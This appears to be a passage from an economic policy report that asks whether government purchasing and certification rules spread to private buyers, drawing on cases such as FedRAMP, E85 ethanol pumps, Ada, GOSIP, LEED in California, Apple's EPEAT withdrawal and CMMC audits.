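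Results for chicken were somewhat different. Ollinger and Rhodes describe a 2015 study by the same research service, which found that approved suppliers' commercial chicken had fewer positive samples than chicken from plants without approval. The researchers concluded that the extra scrutiny had encouraged a modest improvement. But approved plants that did not bid for school contracts also had fewer positive samples. These plants may have improved to get approval, or they may already have been cleaner.

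### Cloud services for US agencies

Large cloud providers, which rent out computing from their own data centres over the internet, have built separate versions of their services for the US government. They did so even though one system can serve thousands of customers at once. Amazon opened GovCloud in 2011 and keeps it isolated from its other data centres. Microsoft later added Azure Government.

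The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), also created in 2011, gives a cloud service a standard security review that agencies can reuse. It does not by itself force providers to build a separate cloud for the government. Microsoft has put both its ordinary US cloud and its government cloud through the review at FedRAMP's "high" level. Azure Government mainly adds promises about personnel and location, such as limiting access to customers' data to screened people in the United States.

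The model can explain this split. Stronger encryption or better monitoring helps banks as well as agencies, so b is positive and the provider can offer it to everyone. Allowing only screened Americans to run the system would be very expensive across a global business, and a German bank would pay nothing for it. The provider therefore builds a separate service for the customers who need that restriction, despite the high cost of a second set of data centres.

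The government has since tried to discourage separate versions. In July 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on modernising FedRAMP, M-24-15, which directs the programme not to require or incentivise commercial providers to build separate federal products. OMB argued that agencies benefit from the money and attention companies put into their main products, and that other customers benefit when companies add security improvements made for FedRAMP to those products. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and on security practices that companies already use.

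A provider may sell a single version to everybody even if the government's requirement hasn't spread. Private customers gain if the provider raises the security of its main product to meet the government's standard. If the government instead accepts the main product as it is, agencies get new features sooner but nothing changes for private customers. The 2024 policy could lead to either outcome, and the same ambiguity will matter for AI models, which companies also deliver as online services. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers would need to know which security features a provider added to its commercial service because of the federal review.

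### Suppliers that stop bidding

Swedish economists tested whether green requirements drive suppliers out of the public market, using 337 public procurements for regular indoor cleaning in Sweden in 2009 and 2010. These covered 722 contracts and attracted 4,699 bids from 341 firms. The average procurement had 4.5 green criteria. The economists grouped the criteria into environmental management systems, eco-labelled cleaning products, vehicles, chemicals, contract monitoring and a mixed category. They estimated how each group affected a firm's decision to bid, the number of bids and the chance that a bid would qualify, adjusting for contract characteristics and fixed differences between firms.

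The criteria had little effect overall. Only requirements for an environmental management system (a set of procedures for handling a company's environmental impact) consistently discouraged firms. They made firms less likely to bid, reduced the number of bids and made the bids less likely to qualify. Requirements for eco-labelled products made firms more likely to bid, and vehicle standards raised the number of bids. The economists suggest that these criteria attracted firms that already met them. Chemical rules didn't deter bidders but disqualified more of them, perhaps because firms misunderstood the rules.

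The economists concluded that green purchasing had generally failed to change firms' behaviour in this market. A firm that already meets a criterion has a c of zero, so it has no reason to leave and nothing to convert. Authorities also rarely checked compliance. Only about 10% of the procurements included a plan to monitor the green criteria, so a firm could have treated some of them as paperwork, as computer makers did with the Energy Star rule in 1997.

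The study may understate exit, however. The economists counted a firm as a potential bidder in a local area only if it had bid for at least one contract there during the two years, so the data would omit a cleaning company that had given up on public contracts altogether or had never tried because of the green criteria. They got similar results when they treated all 341 firms as potential bidders for every contract, but that group also included only firms that had bid somewhere.

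The Swedish data cover only public contracts, so they can't show whether firms that stayed and complied also changed their service for private clients. Cleaning is easy to divide, since a company can use eco-labelled detergent in a school and ordinary detergent in a law firm's office on the same day. An environmental management system is harder to confine to public clients because it covers the company's organisation. This may be one reason why it was the criterion that put firms off, though the economists point to the cost of setting up such a system and the difficulty of documenting it.

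## When do network effects spread a government standard?

When a product has network effects, a government order can add enough users to make a standard worth adopting, even if the price and the product stay the same. Detergent has no network effects, because a cleaning company's clients don't care which detergent its other clients choose.

### Why everybody may wait

Suppose a petrol station is considering an ethanol pump, and drivers nearby are considering cars that run on ethanol. The station would gain $3,000 a year if the drivers bought the cars and lose $2,000 a year if they didn't. If it thinks they will buy them with probability p, its expected gain is 3,000p − 2,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.4. A station that puts the chance at 30% will wait. The drivers may also wait because they doubt the station will install the pump, and then neither side buys.

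Now suppose the local government runs ethanol cars that bring the station $1,000 a year in profit, whatever other drivers do. The station's expected gain becomes 4,000p − 1,000(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. The same station now installs the pump, so drivers no longer have to guess whether it will.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms can get stuck with an inferior standard when they have incomplete information, but not when they have identical preferences and complete information. They called this result "excess inertia." They also discussed how far communication can solve the problem, which suggests that a credible announcement by a large buyer might have some of the effect of an actual order.

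Another obstacle is the installed base, the many users an older standard already has. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered a market that can only move to a new standard gradually. Early adopters then bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility, which can hold the new standard back.

Suppose a programming language is worth $4,000 a year to a firm by itself, plus $10 for each other firm that uses it. A newer language is worth $6,000 by itself, plus the same $10 for each other firm. If 1,000 firms all used the new language, each would get about $16,000, compared with $14,000 with the old one. But if 500 firms already use the old language, a newcomer gets $9,000 by joining them and only $6,000 by being the first to choose the new one. While those 500 firms stay with the old language, the new one is the better choice only when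 it has more than 300 users.

In general, a newcomer prefers the new standard when it has more than B − d/v users, where B is the old standard's installed base, d is the new standard's advantage for a single user and v is the value of each additional user. A government could bring the new language to this threshold by requiring 300 of its contractors to use it. The same order would not attract newcomers if the installed base were 5,000, because the new language would then need 4,800 users. The threshold depends on the rival's installed base rather than the government's share of sales, whereas in a market without network effects the response changes smoothly with that share.

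A new standard can spread without being better than the old one. If a government brings in enough users, private newcomers will follow, even if they would all have preferred that everybody use the old standard. The firms that stay on the old standard then have a shrinking network. Farrell and Saloner call these users "stranded", and they call the risk of moving too readily "excess momentum". A purchasing requirement can therefore help a market out of a deadlock, but it can also lead the market to choose the worse standard.

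### Government cars and ethanol pumps

E85 is a motor fuel made of 85% ethanol. Only flex-fuel vehicles can burn it, but they can also burn ordinary petrol or any mixture of the two. US federal and state rules require many public fleets to buy flex-fuel or other alternative-fuel vehicles, partly in the hope that private stations will then sell the fuel and private drivers will buy the cars.

Corts (2010), in *Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure*, tested whether government fleets of flex-fuel vehicles had brought in E85 stations. Counties had on average one more station for every 100 to 170 of these vehicles, after adjusting for local petrol prices, station density, demographics, politics, and the share and growth of farm employment. The study covered 567 counties in Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri and Wisconsin, which had more than 60% of the country's E85 stations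 at the end of 2007.

The relationship could run the other way, because a fleet manager has more reason to buy flex-fuel cars where stations already sell ethanol. Corts explains in a summary for the magazine Resources that the analysis addressed this by using the size of each county's whole government fleet. A rule that applies to all public fleets will put more flex-fuel vehicles in a county with a large fleet, whether or not the county has an ethanol pump. The finding also held when Corts used instrumental variables. It could still mislead if counties with large public fleets attracted ethanol pumps for some reason the adjustments missed.

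Government vehicles had much the same effect in states with different tax credits and fleet rules. The effect also did not differ detectably between counties with and without stations affiliated with a large oil company, although oil companies had a reputation for resisting ethanol.

Corts gives two reasons why the policy suited flex-fuel cars. First, the cars also ran on petrol, so public fleets could buy them before any ethanol was available. A car that ran only on a new fuel would have forced fleets to build their own fuelling depots, as many cities did for natural gas buses. Those depots would have been closed to the public, so private drivers would have gained nothing. Second, flex-fuel cars typically cost the same as petrol-only versions of the same model, so the mandate need not have raised what agencies paid.

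Corts did not test the second link, whether more stations led to more private purchases of flex-fuel cars, because the available data offered little evidence about it.

### Whether the pumps sold more cars

*Network Effects in Alternative Fuel Adoption* (Shriver, 2015) tested whether more E85 stations lead people to buy more flex-fuel vehicles, using records of every flex-fuel vehicle registered in 3,857 zip codes in Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Minnesota from 2001 to 2009. The analysis compared each zip code with itself over time, after removing its own steady trend and any change common to its state in a given year. One more E85 station made a consumer about 6% more likely to buy a flex-fuel car, which meant 0.87 more cars a year in an average zip code, plus 0.17 more in company and government fleets.

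Shriver also estimated that the first station to offer ethanol in an area needs about 300 consumer flex-fuel cars nearby to make a profit. One fleet vehicle is equivalent to 1.4 consumer cars, presumably because fleets have more incentives to use the fuel, so about 214 fleet vehicles would be enough on their own. Corts's figure of 100 to 170 is lower, but it covers only government vehicles, whose drivers have stronger reasons to buy ethanol than drivers of company cars do.

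Together the two studies imply a weak feedback loop. It took at least 100 government vehicles to attract a station, and each station added about one flex-fuel vehicle a year in its zip code. If each of those vehicles stayed on the road for 15 years, the station would add about 16, or roughly 5% of the number a new station needs. Similarly, in Shriver's simulations the network effect accounted for 5.6% of flex-fuel purchases and 5.3% of new E85 stations. The real response may be larger, since drivers in neighbouring zip codes could also use the station. It may also be smaller if some local trend that Shriver couldn't measure raised both flex-fuel purchases and the number of stations.

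Ethanol fuel did not become widely available. By the end of 2012, more than 27% of federal vehicles were flex-fuel, but about a year later only 2% of the country's stations sold E85, according to Automotive Fleet.

Flex-fuel cars also run on petrol, which made them easy to buy but let their owners ignore ethanol. Shriver cites a 2005 national survey in which 68% of flex-fuel car owners didn't know that their cars could use E85. Carmakers had their own reason to build the cars, because each one earned credits towards federal fuel-economy rules and cost less than $200 extra to make. Drivers therefore had millions of compatible cars, but this created little demand for E85, which usually cost more per mile than petrol.

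### France's open-source rule

In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed a circular on open-source software, which anybody may use and modify, usually for free. The circular told government departments to consider open-source software whenever they bought new systems or made major changes to old ones. Its main aim was to save money. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) examined whether the policy also affected programmers and companies outside the government. Network effects could extend its influence to them, because open-source software improves as more people contribute, and companies find it easier to use when more programmers know it.

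Nagle counted contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, the main website for such work, from 2009 to 2016. The study compared France with 20 other countries that belong to both the European Union and the OECD. It adjusted for population, income per person, government spending and Internet access, and in some versions also for education, home Internet access and unemployment. After the circular, France had 50,000 to 57,000 more contributions a month than expected from the comparison, and 67 to 245 more first-time contributors a month. Contributions rose both during and outside working hours, so paid employees were not the only ones responding. Nagle estimates that the extra code would have cost nearly $20 million a year to write commercially.

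The basic comparison may overstate the rise. France averaged about 20,700 contributions a month before the circular, so an increase of 50,000 is more than twice that. GitHub was growing quickly everywhere, and France, which has more programmers, would gain more contributions than Estonia or Latvia even if all three grew at the same rate. Nagle also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries that matched the real one almost exactly before the circular. The real France had more contributions than the synthetic one in most months afterwards, which is better evidence of an effect.

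Italy passed a similar law in August 2012 but never enforced it, and Nagle found no increase in Italian contributions. If general enthusiasm for open-source software had produced both the French rule and the French contributions, Italian contributions should probably have risen too. But Italy may have been less enthusiastic than France, which would help explain why only France carried out its policy.

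The most relevant measure of spread is whether private companies used more open-source software. Nagle had data from a large survey of business establishments, including 17,615 in France in 2012. Compared directly with the other countries, the French change after the circular was negative and not statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a rise of 0.6% to 5.4% a year in companies using such software.

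That figure comes from an indirect calculation. Every 1,000 additional contributions were associated with a 0.001 percentage point rise in the share of establishments using open-source software. Nagle applied this rate to the 599,000 contributions a year attributed to the circular, which gives 599 × 0.001, or about 0.6 percentage points. The upper figure comes from the same calculation but assumes a stronger link between contributions and use. Neither figure is evidence that the circular's effects spread to private users unless the extra contributions caused the extra use, and the direct comparison doesn't support that.

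The direct comparisons for other outcomes were statistically significant. Nagle estimated 23 to 42 more IT start-ups a year, compared with 229 founded in 2012, and 14 to 42 fewer applications for US software patents, compared with 266. Some economists think software patents slow innovation, so Nagle doesn't treat the fall as necessarily bad. IT employment rose by an estimated 42,000 to 90,000 people a year, or 6.6% to 14%. This implies that each new GitHub contributor led to 48 to 102 new jobs. Nagle acknowledges that these numbers may seem very high and points out that GitHub captures only some of the new contributors. French IT employment may also have been growing for unrelated reasons.

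The study is a Harvard Business School working paper. It provides fairly good evidence that a purchasing rule can draw in more programmers, but only weak evidence that private buyers followed the government.

### Ada

In the 1970s the US Defense Department was paying to maintain software in at least 450 programming languages and dialects, according to an estimate in the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). The department designed a single language, Ada, to replace them, and hoped that commercial programmers would adopt it too. In 1983 it required Ada for all new mission-critical software, such as the programs that run weapons. In 1987 it extended the requirement to most of its other software.

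Commercial programmers chose C instead, and later C++ and Java. By the mid-1990s the department had about 50 million lines of Ada in weapons and command systems, but Ada accounted for only about 2% of U.S. computer applications. The council's committee counted more than 1,000 mentions of programming languages and tools in job advertisements in two newspapers. Fewer than 3% referred to Ada, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%.

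A lack of complementary products held Ada back. Ada compilers, the programs that turn Ada code into something a computer can run, took several years to reach production quality after the language's debut in 1980. The early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. New microprocessors usually got a C compiler first and an Ada compiler last, because C compilers were easier to build and sold in larger numbers. Universities had little reason to teach a language that few employers asked for, and only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes offered it in 1996. Programmers worried that working in Ada would limit their careers.

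Government funding did little to close these gaps for outsiders. The department aimed the tools it funded at its own organisations and contractors, and export controls once restricted the technology. Early versions of Ada also worked badly with other software, because their designers had assumed that everything on the machine would be written in Ada. Suppliers of ready-made components usually supported C programs months or years before Ada programs. The National Research Council reports that many commercial firms therefore chose C or C++ even when their own technical evaluation had favoured Ada.

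The department also allowed many exceptions, mostly by neglect. A project needed a waiver from a senior official to use another language. The department approved most requests but had granted only 31 since 1992. Yet in 1994 Ada made up only a third of the mission-critical code written in languages of its generation. C, which was never on the list of approved alternatives, made up 22%. The council concluded that many projects had simply ignored or manipulated the waiver process, while some managers, fearing that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, used Ada where it didn't make sense.

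Better enforcement would have produced more Ada code, but it might not have done much for Ada's commercial use. The software market outside defence had grown so fast that the department was no longer a dominant buyer, only a large one. The department dropped the requirement in April 1997, and projects no longer needed a waiver to use another language (Kempe 1997, *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD*).

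### Network protocols

Computers on a network need shared rules, called protocols, for exchanging data. In the 1980s, the two main candidates for a common set were Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which international standards bodies were developing, and TCP/IP, which American researchers had used to build the Internet.

The US government adopted the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP, in February 1989, and from August 1990 agencies had to specify it when they bought new networking products or made major upgrades, according to the *GOSIP Overview*. The Internet Hall of Fame reports that governments almost everywhere favoured OSI, as did many American companies.

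But TCP/IP already worked, and its installed base included the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency in charge of GOSIP, noted that many agencies had invested heavily in systems that used the Internet protocols, and that fewer OSI products were on sale. In the threshold B − d/v, B was large and growing for OSI, and d was probably negative because users could do less with OSI.

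The requirement covered purchases but not use. A history paper quoted in Purvy's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) explains that many network administrators kept running TCP/IP because the rule did not prohibit it. In the email thread *OSI*, a contributor named Brian remembers hearing that agencies had to order and pay for compliant software but didn't have to open the box. This is second-hand, but it illustrates how an agency could obey the rule without adding any users to the OSI network. NIST's guide for agencies also had a section on waivers. It is unclear how many agencies obtained one, but they would have had little need for one if buying the software was enough.

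In 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. According to the Federal Register (1994), the panel told agencies to consider their existing infrastructure and the products on the market. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) then removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and let agencies buy products based on Internet standards. TCP/IP became the global protocol, overtaking a plan that, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, would have prevented the Internet as we know it.

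### COBOL

COBOL, a language for business programs such as payroll, is the usual counterexample. The Defense Department sponsored its development from 1959 and pressed computer makers to supply it, and it became a commercial norm. A National Research Council study in the 1990s found that COBOL was still widely used in business and was the most common language in the department's payroll and logistics systems. COBOL made up 11% of the mentions in the study's newspaper count, roughly four times Ada's share.

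Universities never embraced COBOL, so a language can apparently spread without the academic support that Ada lacked. COBOL also had better timing, because business computing was new in 1960 and companies had relatively little old software to abandon.

But COBOL is weaker evidence than Ada or GOSIP. It is unclear how many exceptions the department allowed, or how many users the competing business languages had when it chose COBOL. Companies also had their own reasons to want programs that could run on different makers' computers, so COBOL might have succeeded with less government pressure.

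### Where the outcomes diverged

These cases suggest that a government standard spreads most easily when private buyers can adopt it without giving up an existing network. Flex-fuel drivers could still use every petrol station in the country. French programmers joined open-source projects that already had contributors around the world. Adopting Ada or OSI meant leaving a larger network for a smaller one, which became harder over time as the rival networks grew.

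For network effects to spread a standard, government orders must also pay for something that private buyers can share. A fleet that refuels at a public station helps support a pump anyone can use, while a closed depot for natural gas buses supports only those buses. Similarly, much of the Defense Department's spending on Ada went into tools that outsiders found hard to obtain. The shared input can also be a skill, such as the knowledge of accredited building professionals, and some AI testing tools might work in a similar way.

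A government purchase adds a user to the network only if somebody uses the product. Some states required public fleets to use alternative fuel where it was available and economical, as well as to buy the cars. GOSIP had no equivalent rule that agencies use the OSI products they bought. Ignoring a requirement does more damage when a standard depends on network effects than it did for Energy Star computers. Each Energy Star computer saved power whatever other agencies bought, but an unused OSI product does nothing for other OSI users.

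No single condition can explain the results, because the cases differ in several ways at once and historians tend to remember the dramatic successes and failures. The ethanol policy met most of the conditions but produced only a small private response. A standard could also spread a little even when network effects worked imperfectly. Ada found some users outside defence in commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments, where software failures can be as dangerous as they are in a weapon. These buyers had needs similar to the Defense Department's, so the language's own advantages could outweigh its smaller network.

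## Do certifications spread requirements to private buyers?

A certificate can spread a requirement in two ways. Private buyers can use it to check a quality they can't see, and suppliers who learn to meet the requirement for the government can sell the same skill to others. The best evidence for the second comes from construction, where Simcoe and Toffel measured private use of a certificate and the number of people trained to deliver it.

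### Green building rules in California

The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, launched LEED in 1998. A developer registers a project, collects points for its design and environmental performance, and applies for certification when the building is finished. Simcoe and Toffel put the registration fee at $450 to $600 and the certification fee at $2,000. Extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a 50,000-square-foot building. The green features range from bicycle racks to cleaning up a polluted site.

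Architects, engineers and contractors can become LEED Accredited Professionals by passing an exam on the standard. In 2004 the exam cost about $350 and took time to study for.

Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. By 2008, 40 cities in the state had some kind of green building ordinance. The main comparison left out seven that also regulated private buildings, and the four largest cities, because no other cities were comparable to them. Three more had no match, which left 26 adopters.

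Simcoe and Toffel matched these with 180 control cities that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses, a hybrid car used as a proxy for green tastes. Before matching, the average adopter had about 144,000 residents and the average non-adopter 25,000. After matching and weighting, the figures were 137,000 and 135,000. Incomes and education were also close, although they weren't used in the matching. Adopters still had more new construction (140 building starts from 2003 to 2007, compared with 110), but the gap wasn't statistically significant and the estimates adjust for it.

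By 2008, adopters had gained 2.1 more private LEED registrations than their controls for each year the rule had been in place. That was almost four times the effect on government buildings, which was 0.56 extra registrations a year. Adopters also gained an extra 9.2 accredited professionals a year, or 22% of the average of 41 per city, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

Simcoe and Toffel report a 30% increase in private registrations, which is one year's gain divided by the average number of private registrations per city over all eight years, 7.4. This understates the estimated effect of a rule over several years. The average rule was about three years old by 2008, so the estimate implies roughly six extra registrations per adopting city in total. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013) reports that LEED spread nearly twice as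 fast in adopting cities, but it summarises a 2012 draft, and the 2014 paper doesn't repeat the claim.

Architects and builders also work outside the city where they are based. The median distance between a building site and its architect or general contractor was 28 miles. If the rules worked by training these people, private developers in nearby cities should have benefited too. Simcoe and Toffel tested this by comparing 80 cities that bordered an adopter but had no rule of their own with 291 control cities. The neighbours gained 0.15 more private registrations a year (12% of their average total) and 0.7 more accredited professionals (10%).

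The results for neighbouring cities weaken some other explanations. For example, they can't be explained by officials in an adopting city speeding up permits for green projects, because those officials had no power over permits elsewhere. But the neighbouring governments also registered more green buildings of their own, although no rule required them to. They may have hired the same architects, or the whole area may have had a taste for green building that the matching did not account for.

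### Publicity, prices or trained suppliers

Simcoe and Toffel then tested whether private developers had responded because the rules publicised LEED, in which case the response should have been larger in greener cities. The effect hardly changed with the share of college-educated residents or the share of votes for environmental ballot measures. The estimate for Prius ownership was too imprecise to tell us much, and when they measured registrations per new building, the effect was larger in cities with more Priuses. The evidence against the publicity explanation is fairly good but not conclusive.

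If the rules had worked by lowering prices, smaller markets should have responded more. Simcoe and Toffel compared growth in the number of accredited professionals across cities with different populations and amounts of construction. Five of the six comparisons showed no significant relationship with size, and in the sixth the effect was larger in bigger markets. Counts could mislead because ten more trained architects are a bigger change in a small town than in a large city, but a model of proportional changes also showed no sign that the effect shrank with size. Neither analysis used data on suppliers' prices.

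This left two explanations, which can both be true. New suppliers may have entered the market, and the rules may have broken the deadlock between developers and architects. The growth in accredited professionals supports the first. The deadlock explanation also requires that more professionals lead to more private green buildings, and vice versa.

Simcoe and Toffel studied 244 cities that had no rule and more than 20,000 residents. They used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away as the instrument for the number of accredited professionals nearby. Doubling the number of these professionals within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more private registrations per city by 2008. To estimate the reverse effect, they used new construction as the instrument for private registrations, after adjusting for population. Each private registration led about three more professionals to become accredited.

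Both effects were positive, but the feedback loop between them seems weak. A 10% rise in private registrations led to about 12.4% more professionals, and a 10% rise in professionals led to about 1% more registrations. If a whole region moved together, an initial 10% rise in registrations would produce another 1.2% through the loop. Over all later rounds, the loop would multiply the initial rise by 1 / (1 − 0.124), or about 1.14. This is stronger than the loop between ethanol pumps and cars, but still too weak to keep growth going by itself. Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge that a deadlock requires both effects to be positive, but that positive effects don't prove there was one.

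### How reliable the California estimates are

The estimates above compare cities at a single date, 2008. Simcoe and Toffel also followed each city over time to estimate how much the yearly number of registrations or accreditations grew, relative to the controls, with each year after adoption. The table shows both sets of estimates, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

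| Outcome | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private registrations gained per year of the rule, compared in 2008 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 0.15 ± 0.14 |
| Accredited professionals gained per year of the rule, compared in 2008 | 9.2 ± 9.3 | 0.71 ± 0.57 |
| Yearly growth in new private registrations, followed over time | 1.1 ± 1.4 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Yearly growth in newly accredited professionals, followed over time | 3.6 ± 4.5 | 0.24 ± 0.16 |

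When Simcoe and Toffel followed the adopting cities over time, neither effect was statistically significant. Both became significant without the matching weights, but those weights are meant to make the cities comparable. There may be too few adopting cities for a precise estimate.

The neighbours' results are more precise, but professionals in neighbouring cities were already becoming accredited faster than those in the control cities before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that architects were reacting to the public debate that preceded the rules. But the same trend would appear if these areas were becoming greener for other reasons and would have gained more accredited architects anyway. Simcoe and Toffel found no such earlier trend in private registrations.

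The study also counted registered buildings but didn't measure their performance. Simcoe and Toffel mention engineering evidence that LEED buildings use less energy, though some of it comes from owners who volunteered their data. They can't tell whether the cities' rules tipped the market towards LEED over its main rival, the Energy Star label, or whether the market was already moving towards the more popular standard. They extend their caution about small government shares to markets with mature standards.

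### Apple and the EPEAT registry

LEED spread while private developers were still deciding whether to adopt it, whereas a major supplier tried to leave EPEAT, the Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool, when public buyers already required it. According to AFP's *San Francisco sours on Apple computers* (2012), EPEAT started in 2006 with a grant from the US Environmental Protection Agency and is now funded by fees from manufacturers. It rates computers bronze, silver or gold for energy use, toxic materials, ease of recycling and other qualities, and its registry is free to search.

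In late June 2012 Apple asked EPEAT, a registry of green electronics, to remove its products. MacRumors' *San Francisco to Block Most Municipal Mac Purchases Following Apple's EPEAT Withdrawal* (2012) counted 39 qualifying Macs and noted that many public agencies buy most or all of their computers from the registry. CRN's *Apple Removes 'Green' EPEAT Label On Macs, Faces Backlash In San Francisco* reported that, according to the head of EPEAT, Apple had said its design direction no longer fitted the requirements. San Francisco then prepared letters asking its 50 agencies to stop buying Apple laptops and desktops with city money.

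On 13 July, days after San Francisco's plan became public, Apple reversed its decision. Its hardware chief, Bob Mansfield, wrote that the company had heard from many disappointed customers and called the withdrawal "a mistake" (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012, *Stop the presses! Apple admits it made a mistake*). Apple returned all eligible products to the registry.

The reversal shows that public requirements can help keep a supplier in a certification scheme that private buyers can also use. In terms of the earlier model, Apple first chose to give up some government sales rather than comply, then changed its mind. It didn't make a separate EPEAT computer for public offices, so private customers could still buy listed Macs.

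It's harder to say whether public buyers caused the reversal. Mansfield's "customers" could have been city officials, companies or individuals. San Francisco's own purchases were surely tiny next to Apple's sales, although the company may have feared that bigger agencies would follow. These events also don't show that any Mac became greener. Apple couldn't have redesigned its computers in a few days, so only their listing changed. San Francisco's requirement also missed much of what Apple sold, because it covered computers and monitors but, as AP (2012) reported, not iPhones or iPads.

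### Self-assessment and outside audits in defence contracting

EPEAT and LEED certificates describe a computer or a building, while US defence contractors have to show that their own computer systems protect sensitive but unclassified government information. The defence department made 110 security controls mandatory for these contractors by 2017. At first, the department took contractors' word that they had these controls in place.

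Compliance with the requirements was poor. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that found some of the most basic controls missing. A 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 suppliers that year, 70% said they complied, based on their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum.

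These last two figures show how little a buyer could learn from a self-assessment. Of every hundred suppliers, 70 claimed to comply, and at most 13 of those claims were true. A buyer who knew nothing about a supplier would put the chance that it complied at 13%, and the supplier's claim would raise that to at most 13/70, or about 19%. A private customer would have little reason to choose a supplier on this basis, and a government requirement can't spread through a certificate that nobody has reason to believe. The same worry applies to the accessibility reports that technology companies write about their own products.

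The department designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to fix this. It kept self-assessment for some contracts but planned to require most firms that handle the sensitive information to pass an audit by an accredited outside company. Schoemaker reports that the department estimated a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, and an outside assessment and certificate about $37,000. For roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year, not counting the cost of the security controls.

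The burden fell hardest on small firms. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a congressional hearing in which the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the audit and any repairs, or about $40,000 per employee. Complying could easily cost such a firm more than its profit on government work.

Auditors were also scarce. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that there were 92 authorised assessment companies in December 2025, or one for about every 870 contractors that needed a certificate. A certificate that suppliers struggle to obtain is unlikely to become common among firms that don't need it for government work. In California, by contrast, any architect who wanted the LEED qualification could sit an exam.

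The department suspended the audit requirement on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect. Its memorandum cited "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Contractors still have to meet the 110 controls, assess themselves and report the results. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

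Self-assessment carries more legal risk than it did at first. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the government accused them of submitting inaccurate assessments, among other failures, and didn't need to point to a data breach. The threat of such penalties should make self-assessments more honest. But the False Claims Act punishes false claims for government money, so a commercial customer who relied on the same assessment would need other grounds to sue.

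### The secure-software attestation

The US government also tried self-certification for the software it buys. In September 2022 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to have software producers sign a statement that they followed a set of secure development practices. A common form followed in March 2024. If a producer couldn't sign for a product, an agency had to request an extension to keep using it (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

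The office cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, called it "unproven and burdensome" in a memorandum quoted in MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Agencies may still use the form. The administration had already dropped a plan to add the process to the government's general purchasing regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

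Steve Lipner, who heads the software security association SAFECode, disagreed that the attestation was a heavy burden. His main complaint in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* is that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework. He argues that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the whole framework anyway.

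If Lipner is right, the form cost good suppliers little but also changed little about their practices. It could still have improved weaker producers, but only if they fixed their practices before signing. It could also have helped buyers identify weak producers, but only if those producers refused to sign. The experience with defence contractors gives some reason to doubt that they would do either. The form was also in use for less than two years, which left private buyers little time to start asking for it, and no study seems to have measured whether any did.

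### Did private buyers rely on the certificates?

The strongest evidence that private markets rely on certification concerns LEED. Simcoe and Toffel cite several studies in which certified buildings earned 3 to 5% more rent than others and had higher sale prices and occupancy. For example, a 50,000-square-foot building that rents for $20 a square foot earns $1 million a year, so a 3% premium adds $30,000. That would cover the extra design work and paperwork in about a year, though not necessarily the cost of the green features. Some of the premium may reflect better buildings that would have earned more without certification. Even so, developers had a commercial reason to seek certification apart from the city's orders.

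EPEAT seems to have mattered more to private organisations than to individuals. Its founders intended it for corporations as well as governments, and MacRumors' *Apple Backpedals, Puts "All Eligible Products" Back on EPEAT Environmental Registry* (2012) describes many corporations using it to evaluate large purchases. A journalist in The Next Web's *Apple and the EPEAT, sitting in a tree…* (2012) had never heard of anyone using such a system to choose a personal computer. Companies that buy thousands of machines have staff who compare specifications, so a public registry saves them work. These sources don't establish whether the companies began using EPEAT because governments did.

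For CMMC, the best evidence comes from a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents were still working towards certification after the suspension, or already had an outside certificate. Three-quarters saw value in certification beyond eligibility for contracts, and 69% of that group, or about half of all respondents, mentioned independent validation of their security. But Redspin's business depends on demand for these certificates, and contractors who answer its survey are probably more interested in them than most.

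The survey also asked large contractors whether they were relaxing the certification requirement for their subcontractors. Only 23% said they were and 40% were undecided, so about 37% apparently meant to keep it. These contractors are private companies requiring a certificate that the government no longer insists on, but they require it for government work and may expect the rule to return. MeriTalk's list of reasons for valuing the certificate does not include demand from commercial customers.

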